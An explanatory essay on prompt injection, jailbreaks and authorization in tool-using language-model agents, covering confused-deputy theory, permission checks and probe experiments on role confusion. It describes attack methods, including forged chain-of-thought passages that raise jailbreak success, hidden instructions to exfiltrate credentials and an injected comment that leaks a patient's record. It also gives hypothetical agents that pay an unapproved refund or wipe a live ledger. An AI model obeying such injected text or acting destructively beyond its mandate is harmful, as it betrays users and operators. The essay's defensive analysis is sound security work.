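# Prompt injection, fictional framing and authorization in tool-using language model agents

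## How an agent turns text into action, and where permission comes in

A tool-using agent is a language model together with software that runs the model in a loop and carries out the requests it writes. On its own, a language model produces only text. Once a company connects it to a payment system, a mailbox or a file store, the software can act on some of that text by moving money, sending messages or deleting files. Such connections have multiplied. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world.

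Because everything reaches the model as text, an agent can take a piece of text as proof that somebody permitted an action when nobody did. It can also misjudge whether a request or a system is real, and treat a live database as an exercise or a line of fiction as a business record. Attackers provoke both errors, but both can also happen without an attacker.

### The agent loop

The runtime is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message. It labels each piece with a role, which marks where the piece came from, and joins the pieces into a single stream of text. The model then continues that stream. When the task requires something outside the text, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, for example `issue_refund(order=4471,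 amount=1800)`.

At this point no money has moved. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The runtime reads the arguments from the call, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation as text. It then invokes the model again and repeats this cycle until the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call, or until it reaches a limit. The runtime sends the whole conversation each time, so the model also reads what it wrote in earlier rounds. The sample code in Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, for example, returns the model's previous response along with the tool result.

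Permission comes in after the model writes a tool call and before the call runs. With most tools, the developer's own code runs the operation and can refuse to run it. With some, including web search and page fetching, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, usually before the developer's application sees the response, so a check inside the application would come too late. Surapani and colleagues treat the moment of invocation as the basic unit of analysis because identity, intent, permission and provenance (the record of which source a value or an instruction came from) all have to be brought together at that point.

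### What a role label establishes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes five message roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs. The application sets each message's role. The model generates only the content of its messages, so it cannot turn its own words into a user message as long as the runtime labels messages correctly.

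The labels matter because OpenAI ranks instructions by them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from the company, developers and users can conflict, so the model needs a rule for deciding which to follow. Rules that nobody can override in conversation rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

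A message's role label does not always show who wrote the text in it, however. OpenAI describes the user role as input from end users or a catch-all for other data that the model should have. Developers may submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Anthropic's interface puts the results of tools that the developer runs in their own block inside a user message. Users also paste text that other people wrote. In one *Model Spec* example, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for an email summarizing it for the team. The last line of the article contains an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers and send the results to a stranger. "User" is the correct label for the whole message, but the user may not have noticed that line. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary and ask about the search. A model can also treat text as coming from a role other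 than the one on its label, an error that researchers call role confusion.

### Principals, authentication and authorization

A principal is a person or organisation on whose authority someone takes an action. Surapani and colleagues use the word more widely, to cover five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its helper agents, and the services that execute the calls. They too treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority, and want every later action to trace back to something that person delegated.

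Authentication establishes who a principal is, while authorization determines whether that principal may have a given action carried out. A company may know that a request came from an employee in customer support and still not let support staff issue refunds. Credentials often don't capture finer distinctions. Surapani and colleagues point out that under OAuth, the common standard for letting a program act on a user's account with another service, permission to send email ordinarily specifies neither the recipient nor the task.

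Natural language makes this harder. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* observes that a direct call from one program to another carries the caller's identity, but a sentence in a chat does not. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program led to use its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Unless the runtime reattaches the requester's identity before making the tool call, the agent acts with its own powers, regardless of the requester's permissions. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat a model's choice to call a tool as an input to the authorization decision, which the surrounding system makes.

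### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its principal did not give. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the agent's input, as when a customer tries to override a car dealer's instructions to its chatbot and get a car for a dollar. It is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads while working. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described the indirect kind as malicious instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails or other sources. He called it an "unsolved security problem" in the same statement, which Willison reproduces in *Prompt injection*.

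A jailbreak is a user's request worded to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Sources disagree on whether this counts as prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and poorly written software runs them. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the model's own safety training. Most official taxonomies instead treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST listed it under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification, and Pillar Security's *The terminology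 problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, do the same.

The distinction matters for agents because the adversary differs. In a jailbreak the user is the adversary, and confirming their identity does not stop the attack, whereas the user is usually the victim of an indirect injection. Willison's criterion also explains why agents are so exposed, because a runtime that appends every tool result to the developer's and user's instructions joins trusted and untrusted text on every round of the loop.

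### An invented example: the refund in the story

In this invented example, a company's office agent can read and write files in a shared folder and issue refunds. An employee in customer support asks it for a short story for a colleague's leaving party, in which the head of finance grumbles and then approves a refund. For realism, she supplies the details of a real disputed order, number 4471, for €1,800. The agent writes the story, in which the finance head signs a slip marked "Approved", and saves it in the folder. A week later, another employee tells the agent to pay all refunds that finance has approved. The agent searches the folder for open order numbers, finds 4471 beside the finance head's name and the word "Approved", and writes a tool call to issue the refund. The runtime has credentials for refunds, so it executes the call and pays the €1,800.

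The story supplied a false premise, but no one was attacking the system. There was no jailbreak, because the model had no reason to refuse to write a story for a party. There was also no prompt injection in the ordinary sense, because the instruction to pay came from an employee. The story contained no instructions to the agent, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would have found none.

The rule that tool output has no authority does not clearly prevent the payment either. The second employee told the agent to act on finance's approvals, and the agent can only learn of those by reading files. OpenAI allows this kind of delegation. For instance, a coding assistant should normally follow the instruction files in its project. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision clarified that relevant tool outputs may carry implicit authority where this fits the user's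 intent and avoids unintended side effects. The model has to judge how trustworthy the file is, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. An agent that followed this guidance carefully would probably have queried an approval it found in a short story. But the guidance depends on the model's judgement, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

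In the reverse case, the head of finance signs in and tells the agent to delete duplicate entries from the live refund ledger, but to leave alone any entry with a payment pending. The agent finds round sums and customer names that look like placeholders. It mistakenly concludes in its working notes that this must be a training copy, and clears the entire table because nothing in a training copy matters.

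OpenAI's rule is that a model should act as if its side effects will be real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when it is probably in a simulation or a test. The rule makes sense because needless care in a simulation wastes a little time, while carelessness in a live system can destroy records. It does not extend to the contents of documents, because an agent that treats everything it reads as real will protect the ledger but also pay a refund that exists only in a story.

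### Three questions about a piece of text

Before an agent acts on the word "Approved", someone or something has to determine who said it, whether that person meant it as a real instruction, and whether it covers the action. The table lists five things the agent might find when it looks for approval of the €1,800 refund on order 4471. The head of finance is authorized to approve refunds.

| What the agent finds | Who said it? | Meant as a real instruction? | Covers this refund? |
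|---|---|---|---|
| The story that the model wrote | The model, at an employee's request | No | By its wording, yes |
| A story that the head of finance wrote herself | The head of finance | No | By its wording, yes |
| Her email approving €180 on another order | The head of finance | Yes | No |
| An outsider's email in her name | An outsider | Yes | By its wording, yes |
| Her approval of order 4471 for €1,800, from her own signed-in account | The head of finance | Yes | Yes |

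Only the last row justifies the payment. Perfect authentication would not stop the agent from paying on the second row, where the right person wrote the words but was joking. A perfect detector of fiction would let the outsider's email through because it is serious. An agent that correctly identifies who is speaking and whether they are serious can still pay the wrong sum to the wrong customer if it acts on the email about €180.

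The same distinctions apply to the ledger case. The agent knew who was speaking but was wrong about whether the system was real. Even if the ledger had been a training copy, as the agent believed, the instruction would have covered only the duplicates.

Access control has well-developed tools for two of these questions. Surapani and colleagues keep one graph of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and another of where content came from and where it can flow. They want the system to consult both at invocation. OpenAI proposes that the user and agent agree on a scope of autonomy, recorded in fields that software could check, such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. An action outside that scope needs fresh approval even if it seems to be in the user's interest. None of these records has an obvious place to note whether the speaker was serious. Conventional software rarely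 needed one, because an employee who presses a button marked "Approve" in an accounting program is actually giving approval. An agent that looks for approvals in prose has to infer from context whether the speaker meant them.

### Who can recast a request

Three parties can change whether a request looks real or fictional. The user can do it openly, by presenting a request as a story, role-play, game or simulation. Most of this framing is innocent, like the story for the party. Some of it is an attempted jailbreak, in which the user takes a request the model would refuse and presents it as a scene where a character needs the answer.

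Anyone who writes content that the agent reads can mislead the agent without the user's knowledge. A web page might describe the current task as a drill, and a support ticket might include an invented record of approval. Surapani and colleagues write that an adversary can supply such text as an outsider who controls an email or document, as a provider who misdescribes its own tools, or through a compromised helper agent. The user in these cases has only made a plain request.

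The model can also do it unprompted, as in the ledger case, where the idea of a training copy first appeared in the agent's own notes. The runtime feeds those notes back on the next round, and the model may then act on what began as a guess. The same thing happens with a model-asserted approval, a statement of permission that no principal made, such as when a model writes that the user has already agreed to a deletion when nobody has. OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-ranking content, including their own earlier messages, influence how they interpret higher-ranking principles. Stack Overflow puts the engineering side more bluntly, saying that a confirmation the model can satisfy by generating the right words is not a control. Screening users or filtering incoming documents does not help here, because the model wrote the misleading sentence itself.

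## The access-control argument against letting generated text grant permission

Before language models existed, security engineers had already found ordinary programs that used their own powers at the wrong person's request. Their remedy concerns where the permission check gets its information, and it does not require the program to get better at spotting tricks.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how programmers used the language and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", under which the operating system let it write to any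 file in SYSX.

The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because of the compiler's license, and the output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not identify any line of code as the fault. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse to write to SYSX, because users with legitimate access might want output there, and banning BILL by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to declare whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources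 of authority, the user and the license, which it had no way to keep apart. His solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

An agent has the same parts:

| Hardy's story | A tool-using agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its runtime |
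| The home files license | The credentials with which the runtime executes tool calls |
| The user who supplied the file name | Whoever wrote the text that the model follows |
| The name (SYSX)BILL | The arguments of the tool call, such as an order number or a recipient |
| The operating system, which checked only the license | The service that receives the call and checks only the credentials |
| The lost billing records | The money, message or file that the call affects |

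In Hardy's story, the person who ran the compiler also supplied the name that caused the damage, but in indirect injection a third party supplies it. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this arrangement with agents that operate a web browser. In one scenario, a support engineer asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page leads the agent to a consent screen on another site, where it approves a third party's access to the engineer's account. The engineer's session supplies the authority, the note determines what the agent approves, and the service never compares the two. The unauthorized action went through in all 73 undefended attack runs, across two scenarios and two models. In 92 runs with a harmless note, the agents never attempted it. Hossen's test service required neither a fresh login nor confirmation outside the page, so the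 result is weak evidence about services that do.

### Indirect injection as a bypass of authorization

Surapani and colleagues apply Hardy's analysis to prompt injection in general. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a helper agent for finance without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify who is calling but cannot detect that an email prompted the call. The user had authorized the agent to read that message, but the agent acted on the message's request with the user's authority.

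On this view, the severity of an injection depends on what the agent can do at that moment, however crude or clever the text. Surapani and colleagues therefore want defenders to ask which of the agent's powers untrusted text can trigger, as well as whether they can block the text. Even a perfect detector of injected text could not establish whether anyone had authorized the operation. Training and filtering reduce how often models obey such text. A failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable for the quality of prose, but it is riskier when an attacker can keep trying and some payments are irreversible. Surapani and colleagues want an independent check between every untrusted source and every consequential action. They would also, by default, withdraw an agent's power to make changes once it has read untrusted content.

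This is a conceptual argument from a literature review, and one of its premises is too strong. Surapani and colleagues write that a model treats all text in its context as equally authoritative, yet they also say that training models to rank instructions reduces unauthorized proposals. The conclusion still holds, because even if a model usually ranks its sources correctly, the payment depends on a judgement that the attacker's text can affect.

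### The claim in symbols

Let *u* be the untrusted text that the model has read, meaning text that an outsider could have written. Let *x* be everything else that determines the model's output, including the user's request and any random choices in generation. Let *M* be the model, so that its output is *m* = *M*(*x*, *u*). Let *a* be the facts that the permission check obtains from authenticated sources without going through the model, such as the identity of the signed-in account. The check, *G*, returns either "permit" or "refuse". If it reads the model's output, its decision is

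*G*(*a*, *m*) = *G*(*a*, *M*(*x*, *u*)).

The untrusted text is now an input to the check, so its author can influence the decision whenever two texts, *u*₁ and *u*₂, lead to different answers for the same *a* and *x*.

A particular model might resist every text that anyone tries, but that doesn't guarantee that every possible model would. Suppose the check *G* permits the action when the model writes *m*₁ and refuses it when the model writes *m*₂. Some possible model writes *m*₁ after reading the text *u*₁ and *m*₂ after reading *u*₂, so whoever writes the text can choose *G*'s answer. *G* is therefore independent of the text for every possible model only if every input that can change its answer comes from an authenticated source.

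The argument applies even without an attacker, because a check that reads *m* can accept an approval asserted by the model even when *u* is empty. Authenticating a source does not help if the source only relays other people's words. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a formally verified monitor for tool calls, notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text an attacker wrote. The facts in *a* must originate with someone entitled to state them.

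However, a check has to examine the call it is judging, and the model wrote that call. In *Pincer*, Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out that because the request itself is untrusted, a check cannot rely on trusted context alone unless the user authorizes each request. One solution is to use authenticated facts to fix a set of permitted calls, *P*(*a*), and to permit a proposed call *c* exactly when *c* belongs to that set. Untrusted text can still affect which permitted call the agent makes or lead it to propose a forbidden one, but it cannot enlarge the set.

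Rathee and colleagues define a related property, grant integrity. If a check grants a request with free-form untrusted text in view, it must also grant the request with that text removed. Such text can then cause a refusal but never a grant. Their check still needs to identify the requested file, and even a file name can mislead. An attacker might put a file called `taxreturn2025-corrected.txt` in a shared project and wait for the user to request a summary of her tax documents. *Pincer* therefore replaces each part of the file's path with a random-looking code before a second model judges the request. That model can still make a bad decision based on the user's own words, which grant integrity does not rule out.

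A stricter standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that this is too strict for useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone discloses its owner's availability, as the owner intended. The paper instead compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content, and counts only the additional leaks. An assistant that sends the calendar because of an injected instruction passes, since a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information, but one that sends a password reset code fails. A monitor that refused every call would also pass, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

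### A medical record and a login session

Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant as a demonstration. A patient named John Doe signs in as patient 1. The assistant has a tool that takes a patient number from the model and returns that patient's history. When John asks for another patient's history by number, the assistant gives it to him.

Quarkslab then added a sentence to the developer's instructions restricting the assistant to the signed-in patient, and the same request failed. But when the company supplied a web page that looked like study data and hid an instruction in a comment, the assistant disclosed patient 2's record. The added sentence changed what the model tended to do, but the tool still opened whichever record the model named.

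In the repaired version, the tool reads the user's number from the login session, compares it with the number the model supplied, and refuses if they differ. Quarkslab also gives a shorter version in which the model supplies no number and the tool always opens the signed-in patient's record. In the notation above, *a* is the session and *P*(*a*) contains only requests for John's own record. The application sets the session at login, and the model cannot change it. Even if the hidden comment persuades the model that the study requires patient 2's record, the tool still compares 2 with 1 and refuses, as it did when Quarkslab repeated the attack with the original, weaker instructions.

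Quarkslab tested one application with one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and reports no success rates, so its demonstration shows how the fault works but not how common it is. The repair should hold with other models because the comparison in the code does not depend on the model's reasons. Similarly, in Hossen's tests with a check at the service, the agents still sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one.

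The session check has several limits. The assistant can retrieve John's own record at any time, even when the request comes from a hidden comment. If the assistant could also send email, an attacker might get it to send that record to a stranger, and the session check would pass because the record is John's. The model can also misreport what the record contains, and anyone who sits down at John's unlocked computer can use his session. Real clinics also need more than a check that the record belongs to the logged-in user. A doctor has many patients and a parent may act for a child, so someone has to keep a correct list of who may see whose records.

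### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a version of this argument on 8 December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns that engineers who know SQL injection may expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection.

Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the database command separate from the values, so the database engine cannot interpret a value as a command. A language model has no equivalent mechanism. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data or train the model to prioritise instructions, but David C describes these methods as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does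 not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

David C therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. His main recommendation is to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that do not use a language model. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would give a stranger. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

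Quarkslab's confidence that the tool can fix the problem is compatible with David C's claim, which is about the model. In the repaired medical assistant, the hidden comment can still confuse the model, but it can't change the patient number in the session, much as the values in a parameterised query can't change the query's structure. David C's claim is a forecast, hedged with "may", and a better training method could weaken it. It was still the prevailing view among security researchers in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*.

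### Someone has to interpret the request

The medical example is easy because the rule that patients may see their own records covers it. Payments have no such rule. If John's agent pays €100 to his landlord and then €100 to a fraudster, the account, session and amount are the same, so both payments pass an identity check. Cryptographic signatures do not solve this problem either. Surapani and colleagues observe that a signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a person intended the particular action that followed.

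The two payments differ in whether John wanted them, and he expressed his wishes in ordinary language. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and does not say whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. A form with a field for every contingency could turn that instruction into permitted calls, but people use agents largely to avoid such forms. The interpreter will usually be another language model, in which case the set *P*(*a*) is itself partly generated text. A critic can fairly object that a clean separation between permission and generated text works only for decisions simple enough not to need an agent.

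*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats ambiguity and excessive permission as separate problems. Even when a user clearly tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user normally has to grant a general permission to make transfers. A spending cap of $500 does not solve this, because it would still let the agent transfer $499. In the proposed system, each service uses a language model to translate the user's task into the calls it should expect, and ordinary code compares the actual calls with that translation. The translator reads the user's task but not the web pages or emails that the agent encounters later.

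The reply shows that a system can interpret a request without exposing the interpreter to an attacker's text, but the interpretation may still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, that the translation is right, and that users carefully review each task before submitting it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) makes this weakness easier to see by distinguishing the request as the user stated it, the system's inference about it, and the part of that inference that stored policy permits. Policy can trim a mistaken inference that exceeds a limit, but it will allow a mistaken refund of €1,800 if the limit is €2,000.

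Some tasks also require information that is not available when the user makes the request. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user asking an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns the file's identifier only by searching, so it has to use text from a tool. If the search result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, following it would add a recipient the user never authorized. The paper distinguishes filling in the details of an existing permission from expanding it.

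Hossen's second scenario shows how hard that line can be to draw. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in an integration guide, and the guide gives a web address to which the service will send billing events. Hossen counts registering that address as unauthorized because the user did not name it. Yet someone who gave that instruction might well have expected the guide to supply the address. Hossen's result depends on a rule that the user did not permit anything she left unspecified. That is a prudent default for billing data, but it would also stop an agent from following a legitimate guide. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes the extreme case, in which a user tells an agent to follow any instructions in some outside content.

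Even knowing what a user wants would not establish what an agent may do for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of how agents handle user permissions, points out that a customer service agent must not let a customer's wishes determine its powers, since the customer may want something they have no right to. The company has to decide separately what each customer may have.

### What code can settle

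The refund agent from the earlier example faces both kinds of decision. In the table, "yes" means code can make the decision from authenticated facts without interpreting prose.

| Decision | Can code settle it? | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Did this request come from the head of finance's account? | Yes | The login session |
| Did she approve €1,800 for order 4471? | Yes, if she records approvals in the refund system | An exact match of order and amount |
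| Is the refund within the employee's limit? | Yes | A limit stored in advance |
| Has the agent read an outsider's message before trying to send email? | Yes | The runtime's record of events |
| Which order does "the one from Tuesday" mean? | No | Interpretation, which the user can confirm |
| Was "Approved" in a document a joke? | No | Context and the writer's intention |
| Does an unhappy customer deserve a goodwill refund? | No, though code can cap the amount | A judgement about the complaint |

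A company can move some decisions out of the uncertain rows by changing how people express them. For example, finance could approve refunds with a button in the refund system instead of in prose. Sharma and colleagues cite older research on interfaces that treat a gesture as permission for one specific act. When a user drags a file onto an upload area, the system authorizes only that upload. The interface must ensure that a person made the gesture. Hossen's browser agents pressed the real approval button in a genuine session, so the click did not show that a person had approved.

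The permission also has to cover the exact call. Dongol describes an agent that asks its user, Alice, to approve a reply before sending it. If her approval allows the next use of the sending tool with any arguments, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, and the monitor then blocks Alice's own message. If she approves the exact arguments, the injected call passes only when it would send the same reply. Even then, an attacker who can observe when messages arrive may learn whether the private data matched what Alice approved, because a match makes the reply arrive one step early.

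Because some requests will fit no rule written in advance, *Kairos* (2026) gives its monitor three possible responses. The monitor refuses an action that a rule forbids, allows one that the policy permits, and defers everything else to another decision procedure. *Kairos* also labels anything the agent writes according to what the agent had read beforehand, so that an outsider's text does not become trusted when the agent saves it in a note. Those labels would not have identified the leaving-party story as fiction, but a rule that accepted approvals only from finance's entries in the refund system would have blocked the payment anyway.

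## Experiments on how models judge who is speaking

Code can establish who is signed in, but a model reading a long conversation still has to work out which sentences came from the user. Role labels are supposed to mark the source of each piece of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on those labels. The researchers attacked models with text that imitates a trusted source, and measured inside the models which role each piece of text appeared to have. They conclude that models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, and much less by its label.

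A model may refuse a malicious command in a web page because it registers that the command came from a web page, which has no authority, or because it recognises a kind of command that its developer trained it to refuse. A test that only counts refusals cannot distinguish between these reasons. The results differ when an attacker finds a new wording, because recognising old attacks does not help against it.

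### Forged reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text has its own role label, and the model is meant to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues designed an attack called CoT Forgery to exploit this. A second language model writes a passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. The attacker then places the passage in a user message or a web page. The passage is still labeled "user" or "tool", so a model that relied on labels would treat it as someone else's argument.

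The forged-reasoning attack was tested on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, with six OpenAI models: the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and three sizes of GPT-5. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was between 0% and 4% for the bare requests and for standard jailbreaks. Forged reasoning raised it to about 60% on average, with rates above 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini and from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models. Three models from other developers resisted the attack no better, with rates of 74% to 92%. These were jailbreaks, so success meant producing harmful text rather than taking an action.

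In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues gave agents a command line and a file of credentials, then asked them to summarize a web page. They prepared 100 pages in two versions. One hid a command to send the credentials to an outside server, and the other added a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified the command. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to send the file, whether or not the upload worked, so the experiment measured whether the text led to a tool call, not the resulting damage. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts with most models and 26% with gpt-oss-20b. With the forged reasoning, rates rose to between 56% and 70%, depending on the model.

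The quality of the forged argument had little effect on success. On StrongREJECT, forgeries that justified compliance by citing something irrelevant, such as the user's clothing, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave plausible justifications. Style had a much larger effect, as the StrongREJECT success rate fell from 61% to 10% when a language model reworded the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept their content.

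### How a role probe works

To find out why style had this effect, Ye and colleagues looked at the models' internal states. A model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and recomputes it at every layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers.

The researchers trained role probes on ordinary web text because label and style go together in real conversations. Text with the user label usually sounds like a user, so a probe trained on conversations might learn to recognise questions and requests instead of the label. For each model, the researchers took 250 passages and made five copies of each, one with each of the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool labels. The words were identical in all five copies, so the probe could tell them apart only by the label's effect on the hidden states of the words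 inside it.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For a token with hidden state *h*, the estimated probability of role *r* is

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The researchers call the probability of the reasoning role a token's "CoTness", that of the user role its "Userness", and that of the tool role its "Toolness". A Userness of 90% means that the token's hidden state closely resembles the states that a real user label produces in neutral text. It does not mean that the model will obey the token with 90% probability. Because the probabilities add up to 100%, a gain for one role is always a loss for the others.

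### Style against the label

Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which included gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. With the correct labels, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages and the model's answers stayed at 5% or below. When the researchers removed every label, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning remained at 85% CoTness and had only 2% Userness, even though it was now labeled as user text.

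They repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models, but put real users' messages inside tool output, where an indirect injection would arrive. If the models had relied on the label, Userness would have fallen to nearly zero.

| Model | Userness with the user label | Userness with the tool label | Toolness with the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
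| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style clearly outweighs the label here. The table does not quite support the researchers' stronger claim that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation, since the tool label lowered Userness and raised Toolness in all four models. A linear probe also measures only certain directions in the hidden states, and a model could encode the true label elsewhere. In the agent experiment, most models ignored a plain command in a web page almost every time, so something kept them from obeying it. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorised attack patterns. They could not check that explanation in the GPT-5 models, because probes need hidden states and OpenAI does not release those models' weights.

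### Whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed

The probe readings do predict which attacks work. On StrongREJECT, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness on gpt-oss-20b, more than the model's genuine reasoning, at 68%. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts, half of them restyled, by the CoTness of the forged text. The group with the lowest readings succeeded 9% of the time and the group with the highest 90%. They also changed one feature of the style at a time:

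| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| Full restyling | 20% | 10% |

The values in the two columns fall together, but some are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Elsewhere, the paper reports a CoTness of 29% for the fully restyled passages and a success rate above 80% for the gpt-oss models on the same benchmark, whereas the success rate in this table starts at 61%.

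The larger problem is that restyling changes many things at once. A reworded passage has different vocabulary and sentence structure, and it may sound less decisive or less like the policy discussions in the model's training. Any of these differences could make the model less likely to comply. The fall from 61% to 10% therefore shows that style affects compliance, but it doesn't show that this happens because the model changes its judgment of who is speaking.

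Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, tried to separate the two explanations. Working with gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests on a single consumer graphics card, he found effects in the same direction as the main results. He then shifted the model's hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction without changing any text. CoTness moved but the success rate barely did, which seemed to show that the probe measures something that accompanies successful attacks but doesn't cause them. However, a control experiment showed that the method was too weak to support any conclusion, because shifting the states along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had almost no effect.

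His next method, replacing the hidden states of the forged passage with those of its restyled version, was strong enough to cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. But random changes of the same size cut it just as much, so the effect was not specific to the replacement. Mogford considers the causal account unresolved, but notes two signs against it. About 95% of the difference between the original and restyled states lay outside the directions that the probe reads, and the probe stopped predicting success when he compared only passages in the same style.

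Ye replied in public, under the name charlescye. He agreed that the probe's directions are measurements, not ways to control the model. He claimed that role confusion causes injection, whatever form the confusion takes inside the model. He conceded that the confound in the forged-reasoning experiment is hard to rule out because "destyling changes a lot of stuff simultaneously", and said that the paper's other agent experiment gives cleaner evidence.

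That experiment kept the wording of the malicious command fixed and varied only the text around it. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates. Some stated in plain words which role the command came from, some imitated the role markers of other models, and some gave no sign of a role. In 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest Userness to 70% where it had the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

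Perhaps those templates are simply better attacks for some other reason. To test this, the researchers fitted a regression that takes account of the role each template declared:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.16 + 6.01 *U* + 0.84 *D*ᵤ − 0.64 *D*ₜ

Here *p* is the probability that the attack succeeds and *U* is the command's Userness, from 0 to 1. *D*ᵤ is 1 if the template attributes the command to the user and 0 otherwise, and *D*ₜ is defined the same way for a tool. Among templates that declare the same role, a rise of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8.

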